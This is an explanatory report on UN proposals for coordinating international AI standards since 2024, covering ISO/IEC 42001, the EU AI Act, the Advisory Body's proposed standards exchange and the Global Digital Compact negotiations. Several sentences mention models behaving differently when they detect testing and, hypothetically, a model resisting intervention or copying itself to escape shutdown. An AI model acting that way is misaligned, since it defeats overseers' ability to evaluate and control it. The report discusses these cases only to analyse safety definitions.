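# UN proposals for coordinating international AI standards since the 2024 advisory body report

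## What international standards are and where the UN stands among the bodies that write them

An international standard is a published document of agreed definitions, requirements or test methods that organisations in different countries can follow. Following it is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a market requires it. Four bodies matter most in the UN's discussions of AI standards, and only one of them, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), belongs to the United Nations system. The other three are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, and a professional association called the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

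The number of AI standards from these bodies grew from 3 in 2018 to 117 by June 2024, according to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The Advisory Body, a group of experts convened by the UN Secretary-General, proposed an "AI standards exchange" to help organize these standards. In September 2024, governments took up some of the group's other ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

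All of this concerns AI in general. It is less clear what it can do about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier-model safety covers the testing, safeguards, release decisions and oversight meant to stop these models from causing severe harm. It includes questions such as whether a developer checks if a model could help an amateur build a weapon, what the developer does if it could, and who outside the company can see the result.

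### What a standard contains

A good example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*. It is about fifty pages long and applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. It covers how an organisation manages itself. After the scope and definitions, seven clauses set out what the organisation "shall" do on matters such as leadership, planning and performance evaluation.

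A company that adopts the standard first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and, separately, the effects those systems could have on individuals and societies. It then chooses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. An annex lists controls, and the company may omit some or add its own, but it must record its reasons in a "statement of applicability". Internal auditors and senior managers then review the management system, and the company must correct any failures it finds.

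That leaves the company much discretion. It sets its own objectives and boundary, and if it is part of a larger group, only the part inside the boundary counts as "the organisation". A developer could therefore conform in one division and not in another. According to the introduction, the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and according to a note to the definition of a control, controls may not always have their intended effect. The document also sets no level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back.

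ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, while other standards define terms or set out test methods. ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, defines the AI concepts and vocabulary that ISO/IEC 42001 uses. A test method specifies how a laboratory should measure something. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification also from 2022, covers measuring the performance of machine-learning classifiers. A test method for a dangerous ability in a frontier model would have to specify the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring, so that two laboratories testing the same model got comparable results. A developer with an exemplary management system may still have no agreed test of this kind to apply.

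Conformity assessment means checking, by audit, test or certificate, that a product or organisation meets a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 defines conformity as the fulfilment of a requirement, and an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria. The organisation can audit itself, or a customer or an independent firm can do it. Either way, the result is only as informative as the standard. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 can confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing risk and follows it, but it gives much weaker evidence about whether the model is safe.

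### How a voluntary standard gains force

Citation in law is the strongest route, and the European Union's AI Act is an example. The Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. At the request of the European Commission, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC turn those duties into technical requirements. The Commission then reviews the substance of each standard, as its *General FAQ* explains, and if satisfied cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, this citation gives systems that follow the standard a legal presumption of conformity, meaning authorities start by assuming that the provider has complied. A provider may ignore the standard but must then demonstrate compliance another way.

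The first standard for the EU AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a route to compliance with Article 17, which sets requirements for high-risk providers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 has also become a European standard, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists a Slovenian national edition from May 2026. But such adoption does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act. Standards on similar subjects can therefore carry quite different legal weight, depending on what a public authority has done with them.

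Late standards can also delay the laws that rely on them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Legislators gave the delay in standards as one reason.

None of this is aimed at the most advanced AI models, because "high-risk" describes how a system is used. A simple program that ranks job applicants can qualify, but a general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because it is far more capable. Providers of general-purpose models can rely on codes of practice that the EU has assessed as adequate, but the EU notes in the same law that these codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.

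Buyers and insurers can press companies to follow a standard even when no law requires it. A government department can demand certification in a tender, and a bank can write a standard into the contract with its software supplier, so that departing from the standard becomes a breach. An insurer can charge more, or refuse cover, where a client cannot show that it follows recognised practice. How much this pressure affects a company depends on how much each side needs the other. A small vendor bidding for hospital work will probably get the certificate, while a frontier developer whose model the hospital badly wants is better placed to bargain.

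The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, obliges members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist or are nearly finished. A member may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as national security or protecting health. A regulation that pursues such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other members can rebut this. Governments writing AI rules therefore have a reason to start from an international standard, and those that want to influence other countries' rules have a reason to send people to the committee that drafts it. However, the agreement covers goods, and it is doubtful whether it applies to frontier models delivered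 over the internet as a service, which is how many customers use them.

### Who decides in each body

Member states govern ITU. Their delegates meet every four years in a Plenipotentiary Conference, most recently in Doha in November 2026, to elect the leadership and settle the strategic and financial plans, as Xinhua reported in *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026). Member states re-elected the secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to a second term with 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. The conference also determines what ITU works on. Gibson, in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), counted 179 participating states and listed AI among the subjects of their agreements. Companies and universities can join ITU's technical work and contribute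 drafts and expertise, but they cannot vote at the conference. ITU calls its standards "Recommendations", and they generally become compulsory only when a state writes them into its own law.

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards organisations, one per country. Some are arms of the state, as in China, and others are private, like the American National Standards Institute. Members send experts to technical committees and vote on drafts. The two organisations share a subcommittee on AI, SC 42, which prepared ISO/IEC 42001. A company or government that wants different wording in an SC 42 draft normally works through its national organisation.

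IEEE is a professional association of individual engineers, headquartered in the United States. Individuals vote in some of its standards projects, and in others each participating company or institution has a vote, but countries do not vote in either.

These differences explain why only ITU belongs to the UN system. Under the UN Charter, a specialised agency is an organisation that governments founded by agreement and then linked to the UN by a second agreement. ITU became one in the late 1940s. ISO, IEC and IEEE were not created by a treaty between governments. The UN can invite them to join a project, but it has no authority over their committees or publications. Even ITU has its own constitution, budget and governing conference, so a UN decision in New York does not automatically change its work programme.

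### What a General Assembly resolution can bind anyone to do

Every UN member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The Charter lets the Assembly discuss issues and make recommendations. The Assembly can also make decisions that are binding within the UN, such as approving the budget, creating subsidiary bodies and assigning tasks to the Secretary-General. It cannot require a state to pass a law on AI, and it has no direct authority over companies. The Security Council holds the power to bind states on matters of peace and security.

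Two resolutions from 2024 show how this works for AI. The first is the UN General Assembly's resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which covers only non-military AI. The United States introduced it after talks with more than 120 countries, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Its preamble calls for interoperable safeguards and standards that would prevent fragmented governance. "Interoperable" here means that one country's rules and tests can work alongside another's.

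Parts of the resolution come close to addressing frontier-model safety. The Assembly encourages states to promote internationally interoperable ways to evaluate and test systems for risks before deployment, and to help develop shared standards for training and testing them, but only "where appropriate" and in line with each state's priorities. The resolution contains no test or threshold for danger, and states have no obligation to act on it.

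China introduced the second resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), number 78/311. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), and it passed on 1 July. It focuses on helping developing countries obtain AI infrastructure, skills and technology, again outside the military domain. No paragraph deals with technical standards, but in one the Assembly requests a report from the Secretary-General on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity.

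Within four months, the two leading AI powers had each secured a General Assembly resolution by consensus. Consensus was easier to reach because neither resolution required governments to give up anything. But recommendations can become the basis for binding law. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a resolution in 1948, and governments later turned much of it into two treaties, which the Assembly adopted in 1966. The treaties bind only the states that have joined them.

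### The Advisory Body

The Secretary-General's office raised the idea of an advisory group on AI in 2020, in a road map for digital cooperation. The group began work in October 2023 with a twelve-month mandate. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Its terms of reference called for people from government, business, civil society and academia, with a balance of regions, ages, genders and expertise.

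Carme Artigas, who ran digital and AI policy in the Spanish government, and James Manyika of Google co-chaired the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, and the Chinese academics Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan. People from frontier developers therefore helped shape the recommendations, but members served in a personal capacity and did not commit their employers to anything. The body described its final report as a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in every point, and said it did not imply endorsement by the members' institutions. Governments had made no commitment either.

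The group based much of its case for a UN role on how many countries were missing from other AI initiatives. It examined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none. This gap in representation does not show that a UN forum would write better tests than the existing committees.

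The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published an interim report in December 2023. The final report came out on 19 September 2024, three days before heads of state adopted the Compact, according to the body's timeline. The final report made seven recommendations, and the third was the standards exchange.

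## The advisory body's proposal for an AI standards exchange

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed the standards exchange mainly because the same word could mean different things in the AI standards that several organisations had begun to publish rapidly. In the exchange, standards writers would meet companies, civil society groups and scientists to compare existing standards and identify gaps.

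### Many standards and few shared definitions

For decades people judged AI by informal tests. Alan Turing asked whether a machine's behaviour could pass for a human's, and later programs became famous for beating people at chess, Go, poker and the quiz show Jeopardy. Anyone could follow the results, but the Advisory Body considered these tests neither rigorous nor particularly scientific.

The combined number of formal AI standards from ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE grew from 3 in 2018 to 16 in 2020, 58 in 2022, 101 in 2023 and 117 by June 2024. The pace may have been easing, since the four bodies added 43 standards in 2023 but only 16 in the first half of 2024. However, the group produced these figures by extending a mapping from June 2023 and may have missed some recent documents. The count also excludes national and regional standards and covers very different subjects. For example, some of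 ITU's AI standards deal with running telecommunications networks, which has little to do with whether an advanced model is dangerous.

The Advisory Body complained that AI standards had no common language. Terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" had no agreed definitions or ways to measure them, despite recent work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A large number of standards is not a problem in itself, as the electrical industry uses thousands.

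That is a little too strong, because some of these words already had definitions, though standards bodies and industries did not all use the same ones. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) defines safety once and transparency twice, first as the open and clear presentation of information and then in terms of systems and processes that imply openness and accountability. Fairness is not among the characteristics it defines.

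The group also saw a split between standards for narrow technical checks and standards meant to express ethical principles. For software that ranks job applicants, a technical standard can set out how to measure error rates for men and for women, and an ethical one can require the company to treat applicants fairly. A company could follow both and still not know how large a difference in error rates would be unfair. The group noted that computer scientists and social scientists often interpret the same concept differently, and it called standards that join the two approaches promising but still an aspiration. It also found few agreed standards on AI's energy consumption and too little attention to human rights in how organisations write standards.

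Businesses told the Advisory Body that inconsistent standards and fragmented rules made it more expensive to operate across borders. Small firms in developing countries shared this concern. But a survey for the Advisory Body suggests that poorer countries had more pressing problems. In August 2024, about 70 experts rated the importance of thirteen barriers to using AI for economic activity and development in lower-income countries. Poor technological infrastructure came first, at 4.46 on a five-point scale. The lack of international governance, interoperability and standards came last, though its score of 3.71 still fell between "somewhat important" and "important".

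The group's last complaint was that no global mechanism existed for all the international standards bodies to coordinate. ITU, ISO and IEC already cooperated through a partnership called World Standards Cooperation, and the count of 117 drew on its data. But the partnership does not include IEEE or the companies and civil society groups that the Advisory Body wanted to involve.

### What the exchange would do

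The exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems. It would also debate and evaluate the standards and the processes for creating them, and identify where new standards are needed.

The register is the easiest of these to build. Standards bodies would supply the entries, and a regulator, buyer or developer could look up which standards apply to a system and what their terms mean. The Advisory Body wanted the exchange to work with existing efforts such as the AI Standards Hub, a British website, and hoped that sharing the information would lead standards bodies towards common terms. ISO and IEC already put their terms and definitions in online databases, but ISO sells most of its full documents. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), for example, costs 227 Swiss francs. Users could therefore find a standard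 in the register but have to buy it to read its requirements.

Evaluating standards would be more contentious. Participants could ask whether a standard measures what it is meant to measure, or whether the committee behind it included anyone who understood human rights. The group did not specify the criteria for these judgements, whether the exchange would publish them, or what would happen when participants disagreed. The exchange would also have no power to change a standard, and ISO, IEC, ITU and IEEE would still approve their own documents under their own rules.

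Identifying missing standards has a similar weakness. The exchange could announce a gap, but one of the standards bodies would have to agree to write the standard and find experts willing to work on it. Many of the experts who could help write a test for dangerous abilities in frontier models work for the developers or for government safety institutes.

The exchange proposed in Recommendation 3 would include representatives of national and international standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and the proposed scientific panel. The recommendation does not list governments separately, but they would be represented through ITU and state-owned national standards bodies. The advisory body suggested that ITU, ISO/IEC and IEEE could, if they agreed, jointly lead a first AI standards summit and repeat it annually to maintain momentum. It also wanted to involve the OECD, the World Trade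 Organization, the UN human rights office, the International Labour Organization and others for their economic, ethical and human rights expertise. It did not specify the number of seats, a voting rule or a budget. Frontier developers could send representatives, but would not be required to do so or to share what they knew about their models.

### What the other proposed bodies would supply

The Advisory Body designed the exchange to work with other new UN institutions, in particular a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and an AI office. (Governments later kept some of its recommendations and dropped others.)

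The panel would publish an annual report on the capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties of AI, which would inform standards. Its representatives in the exchange could also advise on technical questions. For instance, if researchers found that models behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested, the panel could explain this to people drafting test methods. But the group did not necessarily expect the panel to do its own research, so its advice would depend largely on what developers and outside researchers had already published.

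The policy dialogue, a twice-yearly meeting of governments and other participants, would help with moral, legal and political questions. The group suggested that the dialogue make articulating "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions" an early priority. A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a developer or government must act, for example by delaying a model's release. This work is perhaps the part of the plan closest to frontier-model safety, and the group assigned it to the dialogue rather than the exchange. That choice makes sense because, although engineers can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous task, how much danger a society should accept is a political decision.

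The AI office, a small unit in the UN Secretariat, would help the standards bodies set up the exchange and would support it afterwards. The group argued that one office serving several bodies would cost less than a separate organisation for each. The exchange would also inform training in developing countries and could share tools that let organisations assess their own compliance with standards.

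The exchange would register definitions, but the Advisory Body also suggested that the dialogue discuss the terms used in technical standards, and it wanted the panel to coordinate a process on what "open" means for AI models. It did not say whose definition should prevail if the three disagreed.

### The word "safety" in the exchange

In a separate box on AI safety standards, the Advisory Body wrote that making AI safe requires knowledge of what advanced models can do, standards for designing and deploying them safely, and assessments of the systems and their wider effects. It wanted standards to move from purely technical specifications to a "socio-technical" approach, which also considers the people who use a system and the society around it. Safety in this sense covers reliability, interpretability (how well people can understand a system's workings), and risks to rights, public safety,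 and national and international security. The Advisory Body hoped that the new national AI safety institutes would harmonise their methods so that systems could meet demanding safety benchmarks in many countries.

It also described safety as contextual, and concluded that people from different cultures should help write the standards. This argument is persuasive for software that gives medical advice or moderates speech, where customs and laws vary. It is less relevant to some of the worst risks from frontier models. A model's ability to help someone make a nerve agent depends little on the user's culture. The box includes no test for that kind of ability and doesn't specify a level at which it would become unacceptable.

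Existing standards disagree about what safety is. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines it as a property of a system, meaning that the system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. This definition slightly rewords one from an older standard shared by ISO, IEC and IEEE, which called safety an "expectation" about a system rather than a property of it.

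ISO's December 2024 specification for road vehicles covers AI in mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties that can support a claim of "the absence of unreasonable risk", so some risk can remain. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, similarly defines *safety* for systems that store electrical energy as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A note to the 2023 entry adds that people should define intolerable risk case by case.

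The difference would matter for a frontier model. Suppose a developer finds that its model refuses to help ordinary users with dangerous biology, but that a determined user can occasionally get around the refusals. Under the vocabulary's definition, the developer can call the model safe if the "defined conditions" cover only ordinary use, but probably not if they include deliberate misuse. Under a definition based on unreasonable risk, the developer would have to estimate how likely the misuse is and how much harm it could cause, and someone would then have to decide whether the risk was too high.

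The register would list both definitions with their sources and the kinds of system they cover. The vocabulary covers any use of information technology, including frontier models, while the road-vehicle specification covers only vehicles. A government buyer could then see that two suppliers who promise "safety" may mean different things, and could ask each what it means. But the register would not establish which definition to use, so a developer could still pick the one that suited it.

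In the debate, a scientist from the panel might also explain how hard it is to estimate the probability of rare misuse. A human rights group might object that the vocabulary mentions life, health, property and the environment but not rights, which the Advisory Body counted as part of safety. Participants might agree that anyone who calls a model safe should state which conditions they tested and how much risk they accepted. That agreement would be an improvement, but the ISO and IEC committees could ignore it.

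The exchange would then look for gaps in the standards, and it would find many. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers safety that depends on a system working correctly, as it does with an automatic brake. Even in that relatively well-understood field, according to its introduction, there is limited information on how to specify, design and verify safe AI systems. It lists obstacles to testing, including the lack of a specification in advance, limited test coverage and the systems' unpredictability. These problems are worse for a general-purpose model, which people can use for almost anything.

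The exchange might ask for a standard method to measure how much a model helps someone carry out a biological attack. If a standards body agreed to write one, laboratories could compare their results. The question of what limit to apply to those results would go back to the policy dialogue or to national governments.

### A forum with no standards of its own

The Advisory Body wanted the UN system to be a clearing house for collecting and sharing AI standards, rather than add to the growing number of them. It said it did not "presently" propose that the UN do more than serve as a forum for discussing and agreeing on standards.

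"Agreeing" could mean that participants settle on common terms, which the standards bodies then adopt or reject, or that the forum endorses particular standards. The second reading seems to fit the group's mention of standards that "would apply globally". The group conceded that even a clearing house might seem a challenging task, but cited progress on a global minimum tax as evidence that countries can act together on complicated economic questions. The comparison is limited because governments can change their own tax laws but do not control the documents of ISO, IEC or IEEE.

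The Advisory Body's interim report had proposed a more ambitious version of the idea, a function to develop and harmonise standards, safety and risk management frameworks. Experts discussed it in February 2024 at a London workshop hosted by the Advisory Body, the Royal Society and a British research programme. According to the Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* (2024), the discussion pointed to possible roles for the UN in creating a common vocabulary, coordinating minimum standards for governments to enforce, and perhaps monitoring and auditing that enforcement.

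Workshop participants also noted that it was unclear whether the standards were for governments, industries or individual professionals. They saw enforcement as an even harder problem, because states guard their sovereignty and many lack the money and staff for it. The final report kept the vocabulary, in the form of the register, and left out minimum standards. This avoided the enforcement problem, but it also meant a company could decline to follow a standard it disliked.

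The Advisory Body allowed for a stronger role later. If safety standards became formal over time, an eventual international agency could use them as a basis for monitoring and verification. Inspectors would need much more precise requirements than existing definitions of safety provide, because nobody can verify that a risk is "unreasonable" without an agreed way to measure it and an agreed limit.

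### What critics said about the exchange

Some critics thought that even a forum went too far. Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, responded to a leaked draft of the report in August 2024 with *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*. He objected that the exchange would evaluate standards and identify where more were needed, rather than simply serve as a resource on the work of the standards bodies. He thought existing networks of governments and experts were already cooperating well, and that involving 193 countries with very different interests would slow things down. He wanted the UN to concentrate on giving more countries access to AI and the skills to use it.

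Kerry's best evidence is that the European Union used definitions developed by the OECD in law, and the General Assembly used them in resolutions. So a common vocabulary can spread without a UN exchange, at least when one organisation has a good definition and governments want to borrow it. Borrowing definitions worked less well for safety, where different industries already had their own.

The final report partly answers Kerry's objection. The Advisory Body wrote that global governance of all aspects of AI was impossible and undesirable, and that it had considered where the UN should lead, help others coordinate or step aside. It also left the first standards summit to the standards bodies. But it kept the task that Kerry objected to, and it did not explain why a forum with no power over standards should evaluate them. One possible defence is that standards bodies are poorly placed to judge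 their own standards, and that a government with few AI experts could use a second opinion. The exchange would then need to be independent of the bodies it was judging, which is hard to reconcile with having those bodies set it up.

Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, was harsher in *UN Attempts AI Power Grab*, written for the Washington think tank CEPA in summer 2024. She listed the exchange among a "bevy of new bureaucratic instruments" and accused the group of holding perfunctory consultations and ignoring most of what it heard. She also argued that UN headquarters was failing to build on the work of the UN's specialised agencies, which were more open to outside participation.

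Her point about the agencies is weaker against the exchange than against the plan as a whole, because ITU would have helped lead the exchange. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) reports that the consultations involved more than 2,000 participants and drew more than 250 written submissions. The group also held two expert sessions on standards, both on 14 May 2024. It consulted widely, but these figures are not evidence that it changed its mind in response. The retreat from minimum standards to a register is better evidence that the proposal changed, although the group did not publicly attribute the retreat to any particular criticism.

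At least one standards organisation, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in ISO, seemed comfortable with the idea. ANSI's *UN Releases Proposed Framework for Global AI Governance* (2024) highlights the "critical role of standards" in its headline and reproduces the exchange's three tasks in full, without criticism. Reporting the recommendation does not amount to endorsing it, but ANSI would probably have said something if it feared losing control of its work.

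The UN's press release made the proposal sound more technical than it was by describing the exchange's purpose as ensuring that AI systems are technically interoperable across borders. In its report, the advisory body was at least as concerned with what standards mean and which values they reflect. This matters for safety because two AI systems can exchange data perfectly while both are dangerous.

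### Why the group did not propose an agency

The Secretary-General's terms of reference for the Advisory Body said its second report might make detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI. The body discussed the idea at length but decided not to recommend an agency for the time being.

During its consultations, the advisory body concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement. Governments also had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Feedback on the interim report had raised the legal difficulty that states would have to accept treaty obligations before an institution could enforce them. The advisory body preferred to focus on what the UN could achieve within a year. Some of those it consulted disagreed and asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth".

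An agency is unlikely because governments have little interest in creating one, but the world may still need one. The advisory body said little about whether it does. It looked at models from nuclear energy, aviation, finance and other fields, and found useful lessons but no model it could simply copy.

The Advisory Body accepted that its view might have to change if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It named several possible thresholds for starting a formal process, including the prospect of someone developing AI systems that nobody could control or contain, and the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state. It also mentioned signs of "superintelligence", which it said the AI systems of 2024 did not show.

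These thresholds would be hard to apply as written. The report does not define "uncontrollable". The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a system as controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning, but does not specify how quickly the intervention must work or what follows if the system resists. A model that its operator can switch off in one data centre might count as controllable until it copies itself to another. Governments would need an agreed definition and test before they could use control as a threshold, and the exchange was supposed to encourage that kind of work.

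The group also warned that because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. It therefore proposed monitoring for threats. The scientific panel could commission research on them, and the policy dialogue could become a place to share information about serious incidents. The dialogue might also debate a ban on developing uncontrollable systems, but the group thought such "red lines" would be enforceable only if countries around the world accepted them and someone monitored compliance. Monitoring for threats would give governments more time to negotiate, but it would not stop a developer in the meantime.

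The Advisory Body listed what an agency could do if governments created one. The first item was to develop and issue AI safety standards, a job the group had decided not to give the UN in 2024. The agency could also monitor systems that might threaten international peace and security, investigate incidents, verify that states were meeting their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. The decision to create it would rest with member states, including those that are home to the frontier developers it would need to inspect.

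## What governments kept and dropped in the Global Digital Compact

Governments had been negotiating the Global Digital Compact for more than five months when the Advisory Body published its final report. The Compact covers internet access, data, online human rights and AI, which has its own chapter, Objective 5. Governments kept the scientific panel and the dialogue, but took out the panel's reporting schedule and the dialogue's work on safety. They did not include a standards exchange.

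The UN ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the talks as "co-facilitators" and wrote each draft. They circulated the first version, or "zero draft", in April 2024 and revised it in May, June, July and August. They issued the last two revisions under a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. States objected both times, so diplomats were still settling the wording in September.

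### How the safety passages disappeared

The zero draft, which appears in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, proposed an annual dialogue on AI between governments and experts from companies, universities, civil society and "government AI safety institutes". These institutes test advanced models, and Britain and the United States had announced the first ones five months before the draft. Participants would have tried to make countries' safety frameworks compatible and promoted "standards on non-military AI safety" from the international AI safety summits. The people who test frontier models would have had a recognised place in UN discussions, though the UN would have gained no power over developers.

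In the May revision, which is in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the co-facilitators dropped the institutes and the summit standards and replaced the dialogue with a "contact group" of government experts responsible for AI safety and governance. EuroDIG, a European forum on internet policy, noticed that the dialogue had apparently been removed. But the contact group would still have discussed safety frameworks and good practices on AI safety, so replacing the dialogue was partly a change of format.

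The bigger loss came in the 26 June revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), where the annual dialogue returned as a meeting of member states to share "emerging best practices on AI governance", with no mention of safety. In July the co-facilitators removed the word "annual" and the stated purpose, and opened the meeting to all relevant stakeholders. A clause allowing the panel's work to inform the dialogue remained in the July text but is missing from the adopted one. Governments had therefore committed to a meeting without deciding how often to hold it or what to discuss.

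Until June, the drafts still included a promise to support interoperable "safety standards as well as risk management". In the July revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), the co-facilitators replaced this with "sharing best practices and promoting common understanding". The adopted text kept the new wording, which allows governments to share their practices without changing them.

The states that asked for the safety passages to be removed have not been publicly identified. One plausible reason for the removal is that most countries had taken no part in the safety summits and did not want the UN to promote standards they had not helped write. The United States also generally objected to new UN bodies, which would have been a reason to oppose an ambitious dialogue on any subject.

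In June, governments added a safety-related promise to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems, which stayed in the adopted text as part of paragraph 55. The Compact's general principles also include evaluation and testing among the stages of a technology's life that need responsible management. However, the Compact now covers only the non-military domain, and neither passage requires a particular test or requires developers to disclose results.

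### The panel and the fund

Under the zero draft, the panel would have reported every six months and warned of risks early when necessary. It would also have supported common definitions and common methods of assessing AI, which might have reduced the confusion over terms that led the Advisory Body to propose the exchange.

The co-facilitators dropped the six-monthly schedule and the early warnings in May. In June they specified annual reports but removed the work on definitions and methods. In July they removed the annual reports. The adopted text provides for assessments of AI's impact, risks and opportunities and leaves the timetable to later negotiations. Six-monthly reports would have suited frontier models better, because a developer can release several models in a year.

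The United States had opposed the panel from the start. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, described a confidential paper in which the United States called any proposal for new UN panels, funds or mechanisms premature. It also argued that the panel might struggle to reach consensus on technical questions and could prove counterproductive. The April and May drafts referred to promoting "scientific consensus", which became "scientific understanding" in June. The change fits the American objection, though other governments may have wanted it too.

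The Advisory Body asked for a 10 billion dollar fund in March, according to Lynch. The zero draft, written before negotiations had properly begun, set a target of 100 million dollars at launch in 2025, all from voluntary contributions. The money would have paid for computing power, data sets and training, mainly to help poorer countries use AI. The target was unchanged in May, but in June the co-facilitators removed it while keeping the fund.

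On 1 July the European Union (2024) told the other negotiators that it still did not understand the "added-value" of the proposed global fund, which it thought would divert scarce money from existing programmes. Ten days later the co-facilitators dropped the fund and instead invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options". The fund's supporters got it mentioned again in the adopted Compact, but the text does not create it. The financing options must be voluntary and take into account the Advisory Body's recommendation for a global fund.

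The European Union also said it could not support centralised structures that sidelined companies, researchers and civil society. This may help explain why the dialogue was for member states in June but included everyone else as well in July.

As expectations for the UN fell, the compact's drafts described its role in supporting AI governance in weaker terms. The zero draft recognised the role as "central". This became "vital" in May, "critical" in June and "important" in July, and the last wording stayed. China wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. The United States accepted that the UN had a unique role but did not want other countries' work on AI to revolve around it.

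The July revision still failed. Surasky's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) reports that the European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the G77 group of developing countries were among those that objected during the silence procedure. According to his partly second-hand account, negotiators reopened three areas: the AI paragraphs, internet governance and the follow-up to the Compact. Devex's *Who will control the internet* also lists China and Russia among the governments that rejected the draft.

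AI seems to have been less of an issue in August. India, Eritrea, Iran and Russia were among those that objected to the fourth revision, mainly over human rights and its condemnation of internet shutdowns, according to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024). Alexander (2024), the former American official who had criticised the Advisory Body's plan, told a mailing list that the AI panel and dialogue remained in that draft. By then, both commitments were vague enough for governments to accept fairly easily.

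### Paragraph 58 and the missing exchange

The adopted *Global Digital Compact* addresses AI standards bodies in one paragraph. In paragraph 58, governments "call on standards development organizations to collaborate" and promote interoperable AI standards that "uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights".

The Compact's verbs depend on how much authority governments have. Governments control the General Assembly, so in paragraph 56 they "commit" to establishing the panel and starting the dialogue, and in paragraph 57 they "request" the Assembly's president to appoint people to negotiate the details. They have no such authority over ISO, IEC or IEEE, so they can only call on these bodies to act, as they do with social media companies elsewhere in the Compact.

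Paragraph 58 names no organisation, sets no deadline and does not define safety. It does not provide for a forum, a register or a progress report, and governments do not promise to use the resulting standards in their own laws. Two standards bodies that published a few joint documents could reasonably say they had answered the call, even if none of the documents helped anyone test a frontier model.

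Earlier versions were slightly more specific. The zero draft called for the "harmonization" of AI standards, which suggests making them consistent with one another, while interoperable standards only have to work together. In May the co-facilitators added that the collaboration should build on ITU's work. In June they replaced this with a reference to World Standards Cooperation, which they removed in July. That removal may have done no harm, since IEEE does not belong to the partnership.

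ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* nevertheless states that "Articles 58, 59 and 60" of the Compact "proposed the establishment of an AI Standards Exchange". This is wrong, as ITU's own numbered copy of the Compact shows. Paragraph 59 concerns linguistic and cultural diversity in AI systems, and paragraph 60 encourages partnerships for training people and widening access to models, data and computing power. The Compact uses the word "exchange" elsewhere, for instance in a passage on data, but never for a forum or register of AI standards. The drafts of April to July do not propose one either.

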